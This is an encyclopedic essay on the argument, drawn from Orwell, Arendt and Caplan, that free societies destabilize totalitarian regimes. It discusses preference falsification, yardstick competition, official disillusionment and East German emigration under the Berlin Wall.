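# Free societies as a destabilizing example for totalitarian regimes

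## The argument in Orwell, Arendt and Caplan

Several writers have argued that a totalitarian regime can never be quite secure while a freer society exists for its people or officials to compare it with. George Orwell, the English novelist and essayist, came close to this idea in 1942 and returned to it in his novel *1984*. Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who had fled Nazi Germany, made it part of her account of Hitler's and Stalin's rule in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951). Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia, set it out most neatly in *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008).

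If Orwell, Arendt and Caplan are right, free countries benefit people far outside their borders simply by existing, and totalitarian rulers have a motive for getting rid of those countries that is unrelated to territory or trade. A free government can also broadcast radio programmes across a border, pay dissidents or arm rebels, but that is deliberate subversion, and a regime that falls to it provides little evidence about the force of example.

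### Terms

A totalitarian regime tries to control all of social life and belief, not only politics. Caplan takes his list of its usual features from the historian Richard Pipes: an official ideology that covers everything, a single party under a leader, police terror, party control of the armed forces and the means of communication, and central command of the economy. Caplan traces all of these to the aim of remaking human nature. More than 100 million civilians died under such governments in the twentieth century. Caplan argues that only a small fraction of the brutality was needed to keep power, and that the rest served to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants.

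Totalitarian governments are a subset of authoritarian ones, most of which interfere less in private life. Caplan thinks ordinary authoritarian governments face only a mild version of the problem. Many of them provide tolerable prosperity, so seeing life abroad is at worst mildly demoralizing for their citizens, and the governments can safely allow it.

The sociologist Greenfeld (2026) argues in *Authoritarianism and Totalitarianism* that there are no totalitarian political regimes. She treats authoritarianism as a matter of authority relations inside institutions, and totalitarianism as a psychological phenomenon expressed in ideologies. Most of the argument would still hold under her definitions, because it depends on what people believe. It would then apply to authoritarian states whose rulers hold or enforce a totalitarian ideology.

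Stability is a regime's ability to survive shocks, including changes of leader, without losing its character. Long survival is evidence of stability but does not prove it. Under this definition, a regime can be unstable even if it never loses power. The Chinese Communist Party has never lost power, yet Caplan counts Maoist totalitarianism as over within a few years of Mao's death in 1976, because Deng Xiaoping cut back the role of ideology in daily life, in effect privatized farming and left behind a milder dictatorship. The thesis that free countries destabilize totalitarian regimes is therefore easier to satisfy than the thesis that they bring tyrannies down.

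A comparison society is a freer society that the subjects or rulers of an unfree one know about and can measure their own against. Political scientists speak of a demonstration effect when people see what exists or has happened in another country and their own country changes as a result, without any pressure from the other. The effect can come from a standing example or a revolt example. A standing example, such as well-stocked shops and contested elections across a border, invites comparison year after year. A revolt example, such as a crowd abroad that has just driven out its president, suggests that people could do the same at home, and it can come from a country no freer or richer than their own.

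### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs like this.

1. Subjects and rulers judge their regime by comparing it with other societies.
2. A freer society makes the comparison unfavourable.
3. That judgment leads some people to act in ways that endanger the regime.
4. Rulers cannot fully block the comparison.

So totalitarian rule is not stable while a comparison society exists.

Each premise can fail separately. People also compare the present with their parents' lives, and a regime that took over a poor country and industrialized it may look fairly good by that comparison. Premise 2 combines freedom with prosperity. Caplan writes that people outside the totalitarian world were visibly "richer and happier", which was true of West Germany but would not be true of a free country in a slump or a civil war.

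Premise 3 does not necessarily follow from premise 2. Someone who has privately concluded that life is better abroad may go on applauding at rallies for decades, because it is dangerous to say so. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. Others may leave the country rather than protest at home, which social scientists call exit. Exit can hurt a regime by depriving it of workers, or help it by removing critics.

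For premise 4, the main question is what a government gives up by closing its border, since any government can close one. The historian Stephen Kotkin, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Stephen Kotkin*, uses Peter the Great as an example. The tsar needed a navy to compete with the great powers, and a navy required industry, officers and technical skill. He had to acquire all of these while preserving an autocratic social order. Kotkin means this to hold for autocracies generally, so he is less ready than Caplan to exempt ordinary authoritarians. The political scientist Ian Bremmer offers a related idea in his J curve, the subject of Carnegie Council's *The J Curve*. Bremmer plots stability against openness. A country can be stable because it is closed or because it is open, and the danger lies between the two, when the citizens of a closed state begin to learn about life beyond their borders.

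Some versions of the argument add a further step, in which rulers see the danger and act on it together. They might suppress a comparison society by ending its freedom, isolate it by cutting their own subjects off from it, or co-opt it by buying or forcing its silence while leaving it free at home. Premises 1 to 4 do not imply this step. Every dictator would benefit from the disappearance of a free neighbour no matter who paid for the operation, so each has a reason to let the others pay, which economists call free riding. Isolation is the exception, since a ruler can do it without partners.

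### Necessary and sufficient

If the four premises hold, the absence of any comparison society is necessary for stable totalitarianism, but it is not sufficient. Even without a foreign example, a totalitarian world state could split in a feud among its leaders, lose provinces to secession, or relax its control as one generation of officials replaced another.

The evidence available for the two claims also differs. If a regime stayed totalitarian through several changes of leader while its people could see a freer neighbour, that would count heavily against the necessity claim. The sufficiency claim can't be tested this way because no modern totalitarian regime has existed in a world without freer societies, so anyone who asserts it is extrapolating from the mechanisms.

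### Orwell

Orwell (1942), in *Looking Back on the Spanish War*, started from propaganda. Franco's supporters believed there was a Russian army in Spain, half a million strong by the highest estimates, when there were at most a few hundred airmen and technicians. Orwell feared that if Franco stayed in power, his nominees would write the history books and record the army as fact. He could see only two safeguards against a future in which a ruling clique decides what happened in the past. One was that the truth continues to exist even when a government denies it, so the government cannot defy it in ways that damage its own military efficiency. The other was that the liberal tradition can survive so long as some parts of the earth remain unconquered. Both safeguards would disappear if Fascism, "or possibly even a combination of several Fascisms", conquered the whole world.

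In Orwell's essay, free territory is a refuge where a tradition can wait, and also the home of a rival army that makes self-deception dangerous for a regime. He does not describe subjects who look abroad and lose faith, so his argument is less about comparison than it first appears. A few lines later he attacks the belief that evil defeats itself in the long run, and asks what modern industrialized state had ever collapsed without military conquest from outside. So in the 1942 essay, free countries protect the unfree chiefly by staying unconquered and, with luck, by winning. The Soviet Union did collapse without such a conquest in 1991, after Orwell's death. He also lists a combination of several Fascisms as a possibility, without explaining why they would combine.

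Orwell finished *1984* in October 1948, though the IEA, a London think tank, traces its main themes back to the early 1940s. The theory appears in a banned treatise within the novel, supposedly written by Emmanuel Goldstein, the ruling Party's arch-enemy. An Inner Party official later says he helped write it, so some of it may not be Orwell's own opinion.

In Orwell's *1984*, Goldstein gives four ways a ruling group can fall: outsiders conquer it, it governs so badly that the masses revolt, it lets a strong and discontented middle group form, or it loses the confidence and will to govern. The last matters most because the rulers' mental attitude ultimately determines whether they keep power. Three superstates, Oceania, Eurasia and Eastasia, divide the earth, and none can conquer another. The masses are no danger either, since they never revolt merely because they are oppressed, and without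 standards of comparison "they never even become aware that they are oppressed". The remaining threats are a new group of able, underemployed people and the growth of liberalism and scepticism among the rulers.

Discontent never takes shape among the proles, about 85 per cent of Oceania's population, because they have nothing to compare their lives with. The rulers take more trouble with Party members, cutting them off as carefully from the past as from foreign countries so that they will believe they live better than their ancestors did. Goldstein calls this the lesser reason for rewriting history, the greater being that the Party must never appear to have been wrong. The need to control the past suggests that conquering every free country would not be enough to prevent comparison, because the regime would still have to deal with old books and old people.

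In the novel, living conditions in the three superstates are much the same, so a visitor from Oceania would find nothing in Eurasia to envy. Yet the Party forbids its citizens to learn foreign languages, and the average citizen sees no Eurasians except prisoners of war. Caplan quotes the explanation on Econlib, the economics site where he discussed the Goldstein chapters in early 2021. A citizen who met foreigners would discover that they are like himself and that most of what he has heard about them is lies, and the fear and hatred on which his morale depends might evaporate. This argument doesn't need premise 2, because contact with foreigners can expose the lies even if the outside world isn't freer, richer or happier.

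Orwell compares the superstates to three sheaves of corn propping one another up. Permanent war uses up goods and sustains the hatred their regimes need. After a first round of nuclear war, the superstates stopped using atomic bombs without making or even hinting at a formal agreement, and they follow an unstated principle of leaving one another's heartlands alone. An essay from the Mises Institute says the powers agreed to confine the fighting to the periphery, but in the novel the arrangement is only tacit. Caplan finds even that hard to believe. He thinks leaders reckless enough to begin a nuclear war would have trouble stopping a few bombs short of ruin, because that is not a focal point, a stopping place that rivals can settle on without talking. He adds that the first senior figure to propose stopping would look like a traitor.

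No free states are left when *Nineteen Eighty-Four* opens, and the novel does not describe an alliance of tyrannies against them. Its three superstates show how unfree regimes might sustain each other afterwards, through hostility and without a treaty. The idea of joint conquest appears instead in half a sentence of Orwell's 1942 essay.

### Arendt

Like Orwell, Arendt begins with lies, but she also has a theory of what sustains belief in them. In the eleventh chapter of *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, she argues that totalitarian propaganda aims to organize people more than to persuade them. The movement takes a fiction, such as a Jewish world conspiracy or a Trotskyite plot, and arranges real life around it. In Nazi Germany, a person's career and even food ration depended on ancestry, so questioning the racial doctrine was like questioning the existence of the world. Only a stronger or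 better reality, not argument, can undermine such a belief. When the organization that sustains the fiction is destroyed, people stop believing it almost at once. Arendt points out that after the war the Allies had trouble finding a single German who would admit to having been a convinced Nazi.

Once a totalitarian movement rules a country, it can make its fiction true there by force, but not in the rest of the world. Arendt gives the example of the claim that Moscow has the only subway in the world, which is a lie only as long as the Bolsheviks lack the power to destroy the others. In the twelfth chapter she concludes that each piece of factual information that gets through from the non-totalitarian world threatens the regime more than hostile propaganda threatened the movement before it took power. The rulers therefore have to pursue global rule, and if they give it up they will probably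 lose what they already hold. She even says that total domination of a single individual is possible only when the whole world is under totalitarian rule.

Arendt's argument changes the second numbered premise, because the outside society need not be enviable. Even a poor and quarrelsome country with a subway would be enough to contradict the regime's claims. This makes her claim stronger than Caplan's, since a recession in the free world would not weaken it. It is also harder to test, because it predicts that any leaked fact will harm the regime, and plenty of facts leaked into Stalin's Soviet Union without visibly affecting his power.

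Arendt also means something different by instability. On her account, totalitarian rulers do not want to settle down, because fixed laws and institutions would make their country one nation among others and kill the movement. The instability is therefore partly deliberate. World conquest would apparently not end it, since she writes in the chapter on ideology and terror, added in later editions, that totalitarian domination carries the seeds of its own destruction. Her account suggests that world conquest is necessary for totalitarian stability but would not be enough to secure it.

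Two of Arendt's points complicate other versions of the argument. First, she describes the movements as layered. Sympathizers surround the ordinary members, who surround the militants, and members and militants each see the layer around them as the normal world. The most committed people therefore have the least contact with outside reality, and they underestimate the risks they are running. Arendt wrote this mainly about movements on their way to power, but if anything like it persists afterwards, comparison with free societies has the least effect on the people whose loss of faith would matter most. Goldstein's treatise similarly describes war hysteria in Oceania as rising with rank.

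Arendt's premises also suggest that totalitarian powers will turn on each other, because a regime that must rule the entire world cannot share it for long with another that must do the same. The pact between Hitler and Stalin lasted 22 months. Arendt does not give a reason why Orwell's combination of Fascisms would hold together.

### Caplan

Caplan had published his version of the argument on Econlib (2005) by October 2005, while he was writing the chapter. He observes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long, and thinks this was mostly luck rather than something inherent to them. Hitler fell to military defeat and faced no serious opposition at home. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. The communist systems were most secure while millions starved, and began to reform when conditions were comparatively good, so bad results did not bring them down either. Their weakness was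 succession. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave labourers, Deng dismantled much of Maoism, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms got out of control.

In his 2008 chapter, Caplan argues that the existence of non-totalitarian countries was probably the most important reason successors moderated. News of the disparity leaked in, and the party elite, who were the most likely to travel, saw it for themselves and lost faith in their own system. Whether Soviet leaders actually lost faith this way is a historical question that needs its own evidence. A regime could respond by isolating itself, as North Korea and communist Albania did, which would keep its pool of future leaders ideologically purer for a few generations. But totalitarian economies improve slowly even when they can borrow ideas, and an isolated regime would fall further behind until foreign powers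 could remove it at little risk.

So the rulers face a dilemma. The regime needs reliable successors to last, but keeping up with freer rivals exposes those successors to demoralizing influences. The masses hardly matter here, because Caplan needs premise 1 to hold only for a few thousand officials, and his premise 3 requires no revolt, only a new general secretary who is no longer willing to sacrifice lives to preserve the system. His argument assumes less than Orwell's or Arendt's, but it depends entirely on the people at the top, whom Goldstein and Arendt describe as the best insulated and Caplan describes as the most exposed.

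Totalitarian rulers could escape this dilemma if there were no free countries. A single totalitarian world government could stagnate safely, because no other country could overtake it or make its elites doubt the system. A few totalitarian states would be almost as secure, since each would only have to keep pace with other stagnant societies. Secession would be the danger, because each additional country might liberalize and "begin making the rest of the world look bad". Caplan finds Orwell's idea of permanent war interesting, but his argument requires only that all societies be equally miserable.

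Technology could also loosen the dilemma by solving the problem of succession. Caplan expects little from better surveillance, since dissent among ordinary people was never the main threat. He worries more about brain scans that could identify secret sceptics in the party, genetic screening for docility, and life extension for the dictator. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, adds that an AI system set to maintain control would outlast any ruler.

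### The odds

Caplan estimates a 5 per cent probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. His estimate falls to 3 per cent if genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate and parents control its use, but rises to 10 per cent if government extensively regulates the technology instead. It is 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and 25 per cent if that number falls to one.

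The last two figures are an imperfect measure of how much free neighbours matter. Both are estimates for a totalitarian *world* government, which is ruled out almost by definition if there are as many independent countries as today. The 0.1 per cent therefore doesn't measure how one totalitarian state would fare among free ones. The 25 per cent is the chance that a single world state would turn totalitarian, multiplied by the chance that it would then last a thousand years. If the first were one half, the second would be one half too. Caplan evidently does not think the absence of a comparison society guarantees that a totalitarian state would last.

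Caplan's figures are also hard to reconcile with the surrounding text. He puts the chance of the scenario at 5 per cent overall and 25 per cent if the number of countries falls to one, which implies at most a one-in-five chance of a single country. Yet a page earlier he writes that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. He may have been picturing a federation whose members still count as independent countries, but more likely the numbers are rough, since he calls them a hazarded guess. On Econlib in August 2008 he added that he had never lost a night's sleep over the scenario.

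80,000 Hours puts the risk of stable totalitarianism at less than 1 per cent, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. The first version of its profile, *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, had already rejected Caplan's 5 per cent as too high because most long-lasting totalitarianism would not be truly perpetual. That objection only partly applies to Caplan's estimate, which was for totalitarianism lasting a thousand years.

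### Caplan's later doubts

In his 2021 commentary on Goldstein's treatise, Caplan gave the outside world a smaller role than he had in 2008. He wrote on Econlib that contact with foreigners would not seriously endanger a totalitarian system, and that paranoia among the leaders better explains the ban on it. This can be reconciled with the 2008 chapter, which was about future leaders, whereas Goldstein is discussing average citizens in a world where every country is equally wretched. A reader made much the same point in the comments, adding that the Soviet bloc had prudent reasons to fear broad exposure to the West. But if rulers ban harmless things out of paranoia, then blocking, jamming or threatening a free neighbour shows that they fear it, but not whether they have reason to.

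A second comment by Caplan is harder to reconcile with his 2008 claim that comparison with the free world was probably the most important reason why new leaders moderated. A reader suggested that growing knowledge of the West had worn away Soviet self-confidence in the 1970s and 1980s. Caplan replied on Econlib that this was "a minor factor" next to Khrushchev's denunciation of Stalin's crimes and his readmission of former prisoners to the Party. The two statements are about slightly different things, and one could still argue that comparison moved Khrushchev, who then demoralized everyone else, but Caplan does not make that argument. Elsewhere he emphasizes who happened to hold office. In another Econlib post he writes that he has long maintained that the Soviet Union would still exist if Gorbachev had been a self-confident Stalinist, and he thinks reform might have taken decades longer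 without Gorbachev.

He also offers reasons for decay that don't depend on foreign countries. He objects that Orwell overlooks power struggles inside the Inner Party, which would be enough by themselves to change the regime in Oceania. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, he suggests that later dictators tend to be milder because a stable regime attracts squeamish, risk-averse careerists, who within two generations vastly outnumber the true believers. If that is right, a totalitarian world state would soften even with no free society to compare itself to, which puts in serious doubt the claim that eliminating free societies is sufficient to keep totalitarianism stable. It also weakens the evidence that eliminating them is necessary, because every case of a regime that mellowed beside a free neighbour now has a rival explanation.

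Nuclear weapons weaken the military pressure on which both Caplan's dilemma and Orwell's first safeguard depend. Caplan argues that a hermit kingdom must eventually open up or be overwhelmed. But in 2021 he observed that nobody invades a nuclear power, and that the Kim family can ignore world opinion however backward North Korea becomes. He meant this as a comment on Orwell, but it applies at least as well to his own chapter. A hermit state with nuclear weapons can fall behind for a very long time before anyone dares to remove it, and its rulers need not send their heirs abroad to learn.

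## How a freer example could weaken a regime

A foreign example could weaken an unfree regime in at least four ways. A freer country's prosperity can persuade people that their own government is to blame for their poverty. A successful revolt abroad can convince a regime's opponents that others would join them if they protested. Discontented people can leave for the freer country. Officials who see how well that country is doing may stop believing in their own system and so hesitate to use force.

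### Judging rulers against a neighbour

People living under a bad government see its results but often can't tell how much to blame on circumstances. A poor harvest could be the fault of the agriculture minister or the weather. If a neighbouring country had the same weather and a good harvest, the minister can't blame the weather. Economists call it yardstick competition when people judge their rulers against those next door and the rulers adjust their conduct to look good.

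*Incumbent Behavior* (Besley and Case, working paper 1992, journal article 1995) models this for American governors. Voters know what taxes they pay, but not what public services ought to have cost that year. Good governors charge the cost, and bad ones charge the cost plus a fixed amount that they waste or keep. Voters re-elect a governor if they think he is at least as likely to be good as a replacement. Costs in neighbouring states tend to rise and fall together, so if the neighbours' taxes also went up, the rise was probably unavoidable. If costs move in perfect step, a bad governor wins re-election only if the governor next door is bad too, so if half of all governors are bad, the comparison halves his chance of re-election.

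The American record loosely fits the model. Governors were more likely to be defeated when their own state's income tax rose (a correlation of about 0.15) and less likely when neighbouring states' taxes rose (about −0.10). They also seem to have trimmed tax increases that would have put their states out of line with neighbouring ones.

*Benchmarking across Borders* (Kayser and Peress, 2012) also found that economic growth relative to other countries affected the vote up to twice as much as national growth did. Voters did not seem to be looking up foreign statistics themselves. Journalists had already made the comparison for them when reporting on the economy. This makes the finding harder to apply to a dictatorship, where journalists work for the government.

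An invented example shows how much a comparison can matter. Suppose that half of all rulers are competent, and that world conditions are bad in one year out of four. Under a competent ruler, the country stagnates with probability 0.9 in bad conditions and 0.1 in good ones. Under an incompetent ruler, it stagnates with probability 1.0 in bad conditions and 0.75 in good ones. The country has just had a stagnant year, and its people wonder whether their ruler is competent.

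If citizens know nothing about the outside world, they must average over the conditions. A competent ruler would have produced a stagnant year with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, and an incompetent one with probability 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.8125. The chance that their ruler is competent is therefore 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.8125), or about 27 per cent. News of a neighbour changes the calculation because it shows what the conditions were.

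| What people learn about a neighbour | Calculation | Belief that their own ruler is competent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.8125) | 27% |
| It is thriving, so conditions were good | 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.75) | 12% |
| It is struggling too, so conditions were bad | 0.9 / (0.9 + 1.0) | 47% |

A failing free society therefore protects the regime. When citizens can see a struggling neighbour, their confidence in the ruler returns almost to its initial 50 per cent, well above what it would be if the border were sealed. A dictator who wants to be thought competent should let in bad news from abroad rather than block all foreign news.

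In the table, the neighbour's fortunes count as proof of what the conditions were. That is too strong, because a neighbour may stagnate under an incompetent ruler of its own. If people allow for this, and think the neighbour's ruler is as likely to be incompetent as their own was, the 12 per cent becomes 14 and the 47 becomes 34, so a struggling neighbour still helps the regime, but by less.

The effect of a neighbour's example also depends on the regime's excuse for stagnation. If conditions change at random from year to year, people hardly need the comparison. Two stagnant years in a row lower their confidence to 12 per cent without it, about as low as one year beside a thriving neighbour. If conditions are instead permanent, and three times as likely to be good as bad, the ruler can blame everything on something lasting, such as the damage left by a war. Confidence would still be at 26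 per cent after five stagnant years, because lasting damage explains five bad years nearly as well as it explains one. A thriving neighbour that had been through the same war would lower it to below 2 per cent in two years. A regime that blames foreign sanctions is safer, because its neighbour isn't under sanctions and so the neighbour's success is no evidence about the ruler.

A freer country gives people a continuing example against which to judge their own, and the example is most effective when the two countries are similar. People also seem to prefer comparisons with nearby places. In a survey in Mexico for *Which Comparison Counts?* (2026), respondents were asked to choose which other municipalities to compare with their own, and they preferred nearby ones. If the same preference holds between countries, South Korea should trouble North Korea's rulers more than Norway does, even if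 Norwegians are richer.

In Besley and Case's model, voters consider both whether the governor is bad and whether a replacement would be better. People living under a dictatorship may be certain that their ruler is incompetent but expect the next one to be no better. A thriving free society gives them evidence on both points, because it suggests that a different system would do better. A failing free society makes the ruler's excuses more believable and the alternative less attractive.

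Officials can make the same comparison, probably with better figures, and may respond by copying, as the governors did. A party that copied enough of its neighbour's ways would stop being totalitarian, even if no one protested.

### Coordination

When people in a dictatorship decide that their ruler is incompetent, they cannot vote the ruler out. Each person has to choose whether to say so in public, and how safe that is depends on how many others do the same.

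Kuran became interested in this subject because revolutions keep surprising people. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989) recounts that a CIA study found Iran to be an island of stability in September 1977, 16 months before the Shah went into exile. As late as December 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini's own lieutenants were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. Yet afterwards writers easily listed reasons why the Shah had been bound to fall. Kuran's explanation is that people falsify their preferences as long as the opposition looks weak, so nobody, including the discontented themselves, knows how many people are discontented.

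After communism collapsed in eastern Europe, Kuran (1991), in *Now out of Never*, applied the idea there. He illustrates it with a society of ten people. Each has a threshold, which is the percentage of the population that must already be in open opposition before he or she will join. The thresholds are:

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

The first person protests whatever anyone else does, so open opposition stands at 10 per cent. Nobody else will join at that level, and the society could look calm for decades. Then something turns the second person a little further against the regime, and her threshold for joining drops from 20 to 10 per cent. She joins, and opposition rises to 20 per cent. That is enough for the third person, who raises it to 30 per cent and brings in the fourth. The process continues until the ninth person joins and opposition reaches 90 per cent. The tenth, whose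 threshold is 100 per cent, stays loyal.

Small differences in people's thresholds can decide the outcome. If the third person's threshold had been 30 instead of 20, the second would still have joined the first, but the protest would have stopped at 20 per cent. Beforehand, an observer would have seen one dissident and nine loyal citizens in either society.

In Kuran's 1989 version, the threshold comes from two things that people weigh against each other. One is the reward or punishment for taking a side in public. The other is the discomfort of professing an opinion they don't hold, which Kuran described to the political scientist Yascha Mounk as a cost that varies from person to person. The benefits of a better government do not enter into it, because one person among millions will not decide whether it comes. Let x be someone's private opinion, from 0 (wholly for the government) to 1 (wholly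 for the opposition), and let S be the share of people they expect to side with the opposition. They join it when

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

F is the payoff from being known as an opponent of the government, and f is the payoff from being known as a supporter. Each payoff grows with the size of that side. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which increases as a person's public position gets closer to their private one. The threshold is the value of S at which the two sides of the inequality are equal.

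News from abroad can affect different parts of this inequality. A standing example mainly raises x, as when someone concludes from years of foreign television that another system works better. The threshold then falls, usually slowly. A revolt abroad can lower the threshold without changing anyone's opinion of the government. If the police there stood aside, loyalty at home looks less necessary, which lowers f. People may also guess that everyone around them has seen the same pictures, and so expect a higher S. This does not change the threshold, but it has the same effect because people think they have reached it. Either kind of news could have moved the second of Kuran's ten people. According to Gimelstein's (2013) summary of *Now out of Never*, Kuran attributes 1989 partly to the example of successful demonstrations in neighbouring countries and partly to glasnost, Gorbachev's relaxation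 of censorship, which let people hear how discontented others were.

*Lesson 8*, a University of Rochester teaching text, simplifies the model by assuming that everyone already wants the regime gone. Each person would join a protest only if it was going to be large enough to succeed. Universal silence can then continue, because nobody gains by protesting alone. But a universal revolt is equally consistent with what everyone wants, and a change in what people expect of each other is enough to move them from one to the other. Under this assumption, more evidence of how well foreigners live would make no difference, because nobody needs persuading that the regime should go.

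The model implies that totalitarian rulers would not necessarily be safe in a world without free societies, because the encouraging news does not have to come from a free country. Kuran applies the model to the revolutions in Russia in 1917 and Iran in 1979, neither of which led to a lasting free society. If every country were totalitarian, people would have no free society to envy, but a mutiny in one country could still encourage people in the next.

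Kuran's theory is hard to test. Nobody can measure thresholds in advance, and he predicts that revolutions will continue to surprise the world, so both decades of quiet and a sudden collapse are consistent with it. Some evidence about the protesters of 1989 also fits poorly with its details. Saxonberg (1999), in *The 'Velvet Revolution' and the Limits of Rational Choice Models*, points out that Czechoslovaks demonstrated after working hours and seldom marched from their workplaces together, so organizers could not check who had come and neighbours could not punish those who had stayed at home. That makes it unlikely that people went mainly to protect their reputations, at least early on. Honesty and a declining fear of the police must have counted for more.

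A survey of Leipzig residents conflicts with another of Kuran's assumptions, that people ignore their own influence because it is negligible. According to *Dissident Groups, Personal Networks, and Spontaneous Cooperation*, political discontent motivated people to join the 1989 demonstrations when combined with a sense of personal influence. However, the researchers carried out the survey in the autumn of 1990, after the protests had succeeded, and people may have remembered feeling more powerful than they had felt at the time.

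### Envy, resignation and exit

The idea that an unfavourable comparison leads to rebellion resembles the older theory of relative deprivation, which holds that people rebel when they get less than they think they are entitled to. On this theory, a richer neighbour should make revolt more likely by raising what people feel entitled to. The theory has a poor record. In his notes to *Now out of Never*, Kuran cites David Snyder and Charles Tilly's work on hardship and collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960 as evidence against it, along with a critical review by Steven Finkel and James Rule.

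His model suggests why discontent is a bad predictor. Take ten people, one with a threshold of 0 and nine with a threshold of 20. Their average threshold is 18, against 46 in the society where opposition reached 90 per cent, so they are on average much readier to rebel. But only one of them protests, because nobody is willing to be second. A free neighbour could therefore make an entire population more discontented year after year without any visible result.

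The discontent may also turn into resentment or resignation. Someone who learns that foreigners live better may resent them, and a government can encourage this by claiming that the foreigners got rich at its people's expense. Others become resigned. This can be a sensible reaction, since knowing how much better life could be makes living under the regime more unpleasant without making protest any safer. For a totalitarian ruler, who wants believers, widespread resignation is a partial failure even if his hold on power is no weaker.

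The standing example of a freer society may also lead subjects to leave, if they can get across the border. Besley and Case regard moving to another state as a slow and often costly alternative to voting out a governor, but people in a dictatorship have no such vote, and leaving may be safer than protesting. Departures can prevent a revolt. In Kuran's ten-person society, if the one person with a threshold of 0 emigrates, the second person's change of heart no longer matters, because she has nobody to join. But when thousands leave at once, those who stay learn how many others were unhappy. The economist Albert Hirschman concluded that flight and protest had reinforced each other in East Germany in 1989.

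### Loss of belief among officials

Unarmed crowds can't defeat an army that is willing to shoot them, so the outcome of a protest depends heavily on the people who give and receive the orders. According to *Lesson 8*, the police and security services in eastern Europe in 1989 either left the crowds alone or attacked them too weakly to stop the protests. The leaders then realized they no longer had enough force to govern, and gave up power.

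An official might hold back from using force because he no longer believes the system is worth killing for. Caplan attributes this effect to travel and news of the outside world, and it comes from the ongoing example of a freer society. An official might also hold back because he still believes in the system but expects it to lose, and doesn't want to be the man who gave the order. The example of a revolt elsewhere is more likely to have this second effect, particularly if officers abroad have just gone on trial.

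Kuran's model applies to officials too. The 1989 version gives some people more weight than others, and he remarks that a lieutenant in the capital matters more than a peasant in an isolated region. A comparison that reaches only a few thousand officers and party secretaries could therefore do more damage than one that reaches millions of villagers. Officials also have thresholds. A colonel who refuses an order alone may be shot, but if most of the other colonels have refused, obeying becomes more dangerous than refusing. Officials have at least as much reason as anyone to hide their doubts, so a dictator may not learn that his officers have lost faith in the regime until he needs their support.

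It is difficult to tell afterwards which officials had lost their faith. Gimelstein notes that Kuran sees preference falsification in the opposite direction once the revolutions of 1989 were under way, when people who still favoured the old order pretended not to. A minister who gave in that November might have been disillusioned for twenty years, or might only have become frightened in the past week. Officials in eastern Europe also had a plainer reason to hesitate, because Gorbachev was not going to send Soviet tanks to help them.

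Even where belief had clearly decayed, a foreign example need not have been the cause. Sociologist Daniel Chirot's *What Happened in Eastern Europe in 1989?* looks for an explanation in communism's ideological base and its rulers' political will, but both could have weakened for domestic reasons, such as the careerism that Caplan expects in any long-lived regime. Others explain the events of 1989 differently. According to the New York Review of Books, Poles and Catholics like to emphasize the Polish pope's visits, while Germans and Hungarians single out the Hungarian reform communists who opened the Iron Curtain and let East Germans escape.

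A revolt abroad can also make rulers harsher. Kuran thinks that small concessions, such as those the Czechoslovak government made, encouraged protesters to demand more. A dictator watching from another country could conclude that it is better to concede nothing and shoot early. Many totalitarian rulers will not need a foreign example to reach that conclusion. Kuran observes that revolutionary regimes invariably turn to repression and indoctrination, and he thinks a major reason is that their leaders remember how quickly support for the previous government crumbled.

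## West German television and the flight from East Germany

East Germany was a communist state next to a richer and freer country where people spoke the same language. By the 1980s most East Germans regularly watched West German television, but in two corners of the country hills or distance kept the signal out. Researchers can therefore compare people who could receive it with people who could not, which makes East Germany the best-measured case of a free society serving as an example to people under a totalitarian regime.

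### The flight and the Wall

At least three million people moved from east to west between the end of the war in 1945 and August 1961, according to *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* (2025), a study of East German emigration. Not all of them were choosing between two systems, since millions of Germans were already on the move in 1945 and neither German state existed until 1949. But East Germany's internal statistics recorded a loss of about 250,000 people a year in the state's first few years. Most of those who left were young and well educated. Their departure deprived the economy of labour and contradicted the ruling party's claim that socialism was popular and superior.

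The East German government made emigration illegal in 1952 and began to fortify the border, but people could still leave by crossing from East to West Berlin. In August 1961 the government built a wall around West Berlin, and emigration fell to between 25,000 and 40,000 a year. For the next two decades it gave exit visas mainly to people it regarded as a burden, such as pensioners and the sick.

Hirschman argued in 1970 that exit tends to weaken protest, which he called voice, because it removes the people who would have complained most. East German officials acted on much the same idea. HuffPost's *The Largest Human Rights Movement in the East* describes how Roland Jahn received a 22-month sentence in 1982 for displaying the flag of Solidarity, the Polish opposition movement. A year later the government forced him to move to West Germany. He became a journalist there and kept supporting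 his former colleagues in the East, so expulsion did not entirely silence him.

The visa system also helped officials find people who had kept their discontent to themselves. Officials usually refused a first application, and applicants risked losing their jobs, so anyone who kept applying had shown that they might cause trouble. The government could then let them leave the country.

This policy began to fail in the 1980s. East Germany was close to bankruptcy in 1983, and West Germany offered two loans of a billion marks each on condition that it relax its travel and emigration rules. Soviet leaders, who wanted a disarmament agreement, also pressed for concessions. Foreign governments therefore helped bring about the reform that followed, but they did not create the demand to leave that it revealed. First applications for exit visas rose from about 10,300 a year to 57,600 in 1984, and departures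 rose from 32,800 to 74,000.

The East German government hoped to get rid of troublemakers by letting them leave. *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* uses the state's own crime database to show that ordinary crime fell by about 14 per cent after the wave of departures. But attempts to cross the border illegally rose from about 5,000 a year to more than 13,200, and people in the counties that had lost the most residents became more likely to try. Those who left gave their friends and relatives a contact in the West and showed them how to get there. An internal government report estimated that every permitted exit produced one or two new applicants.

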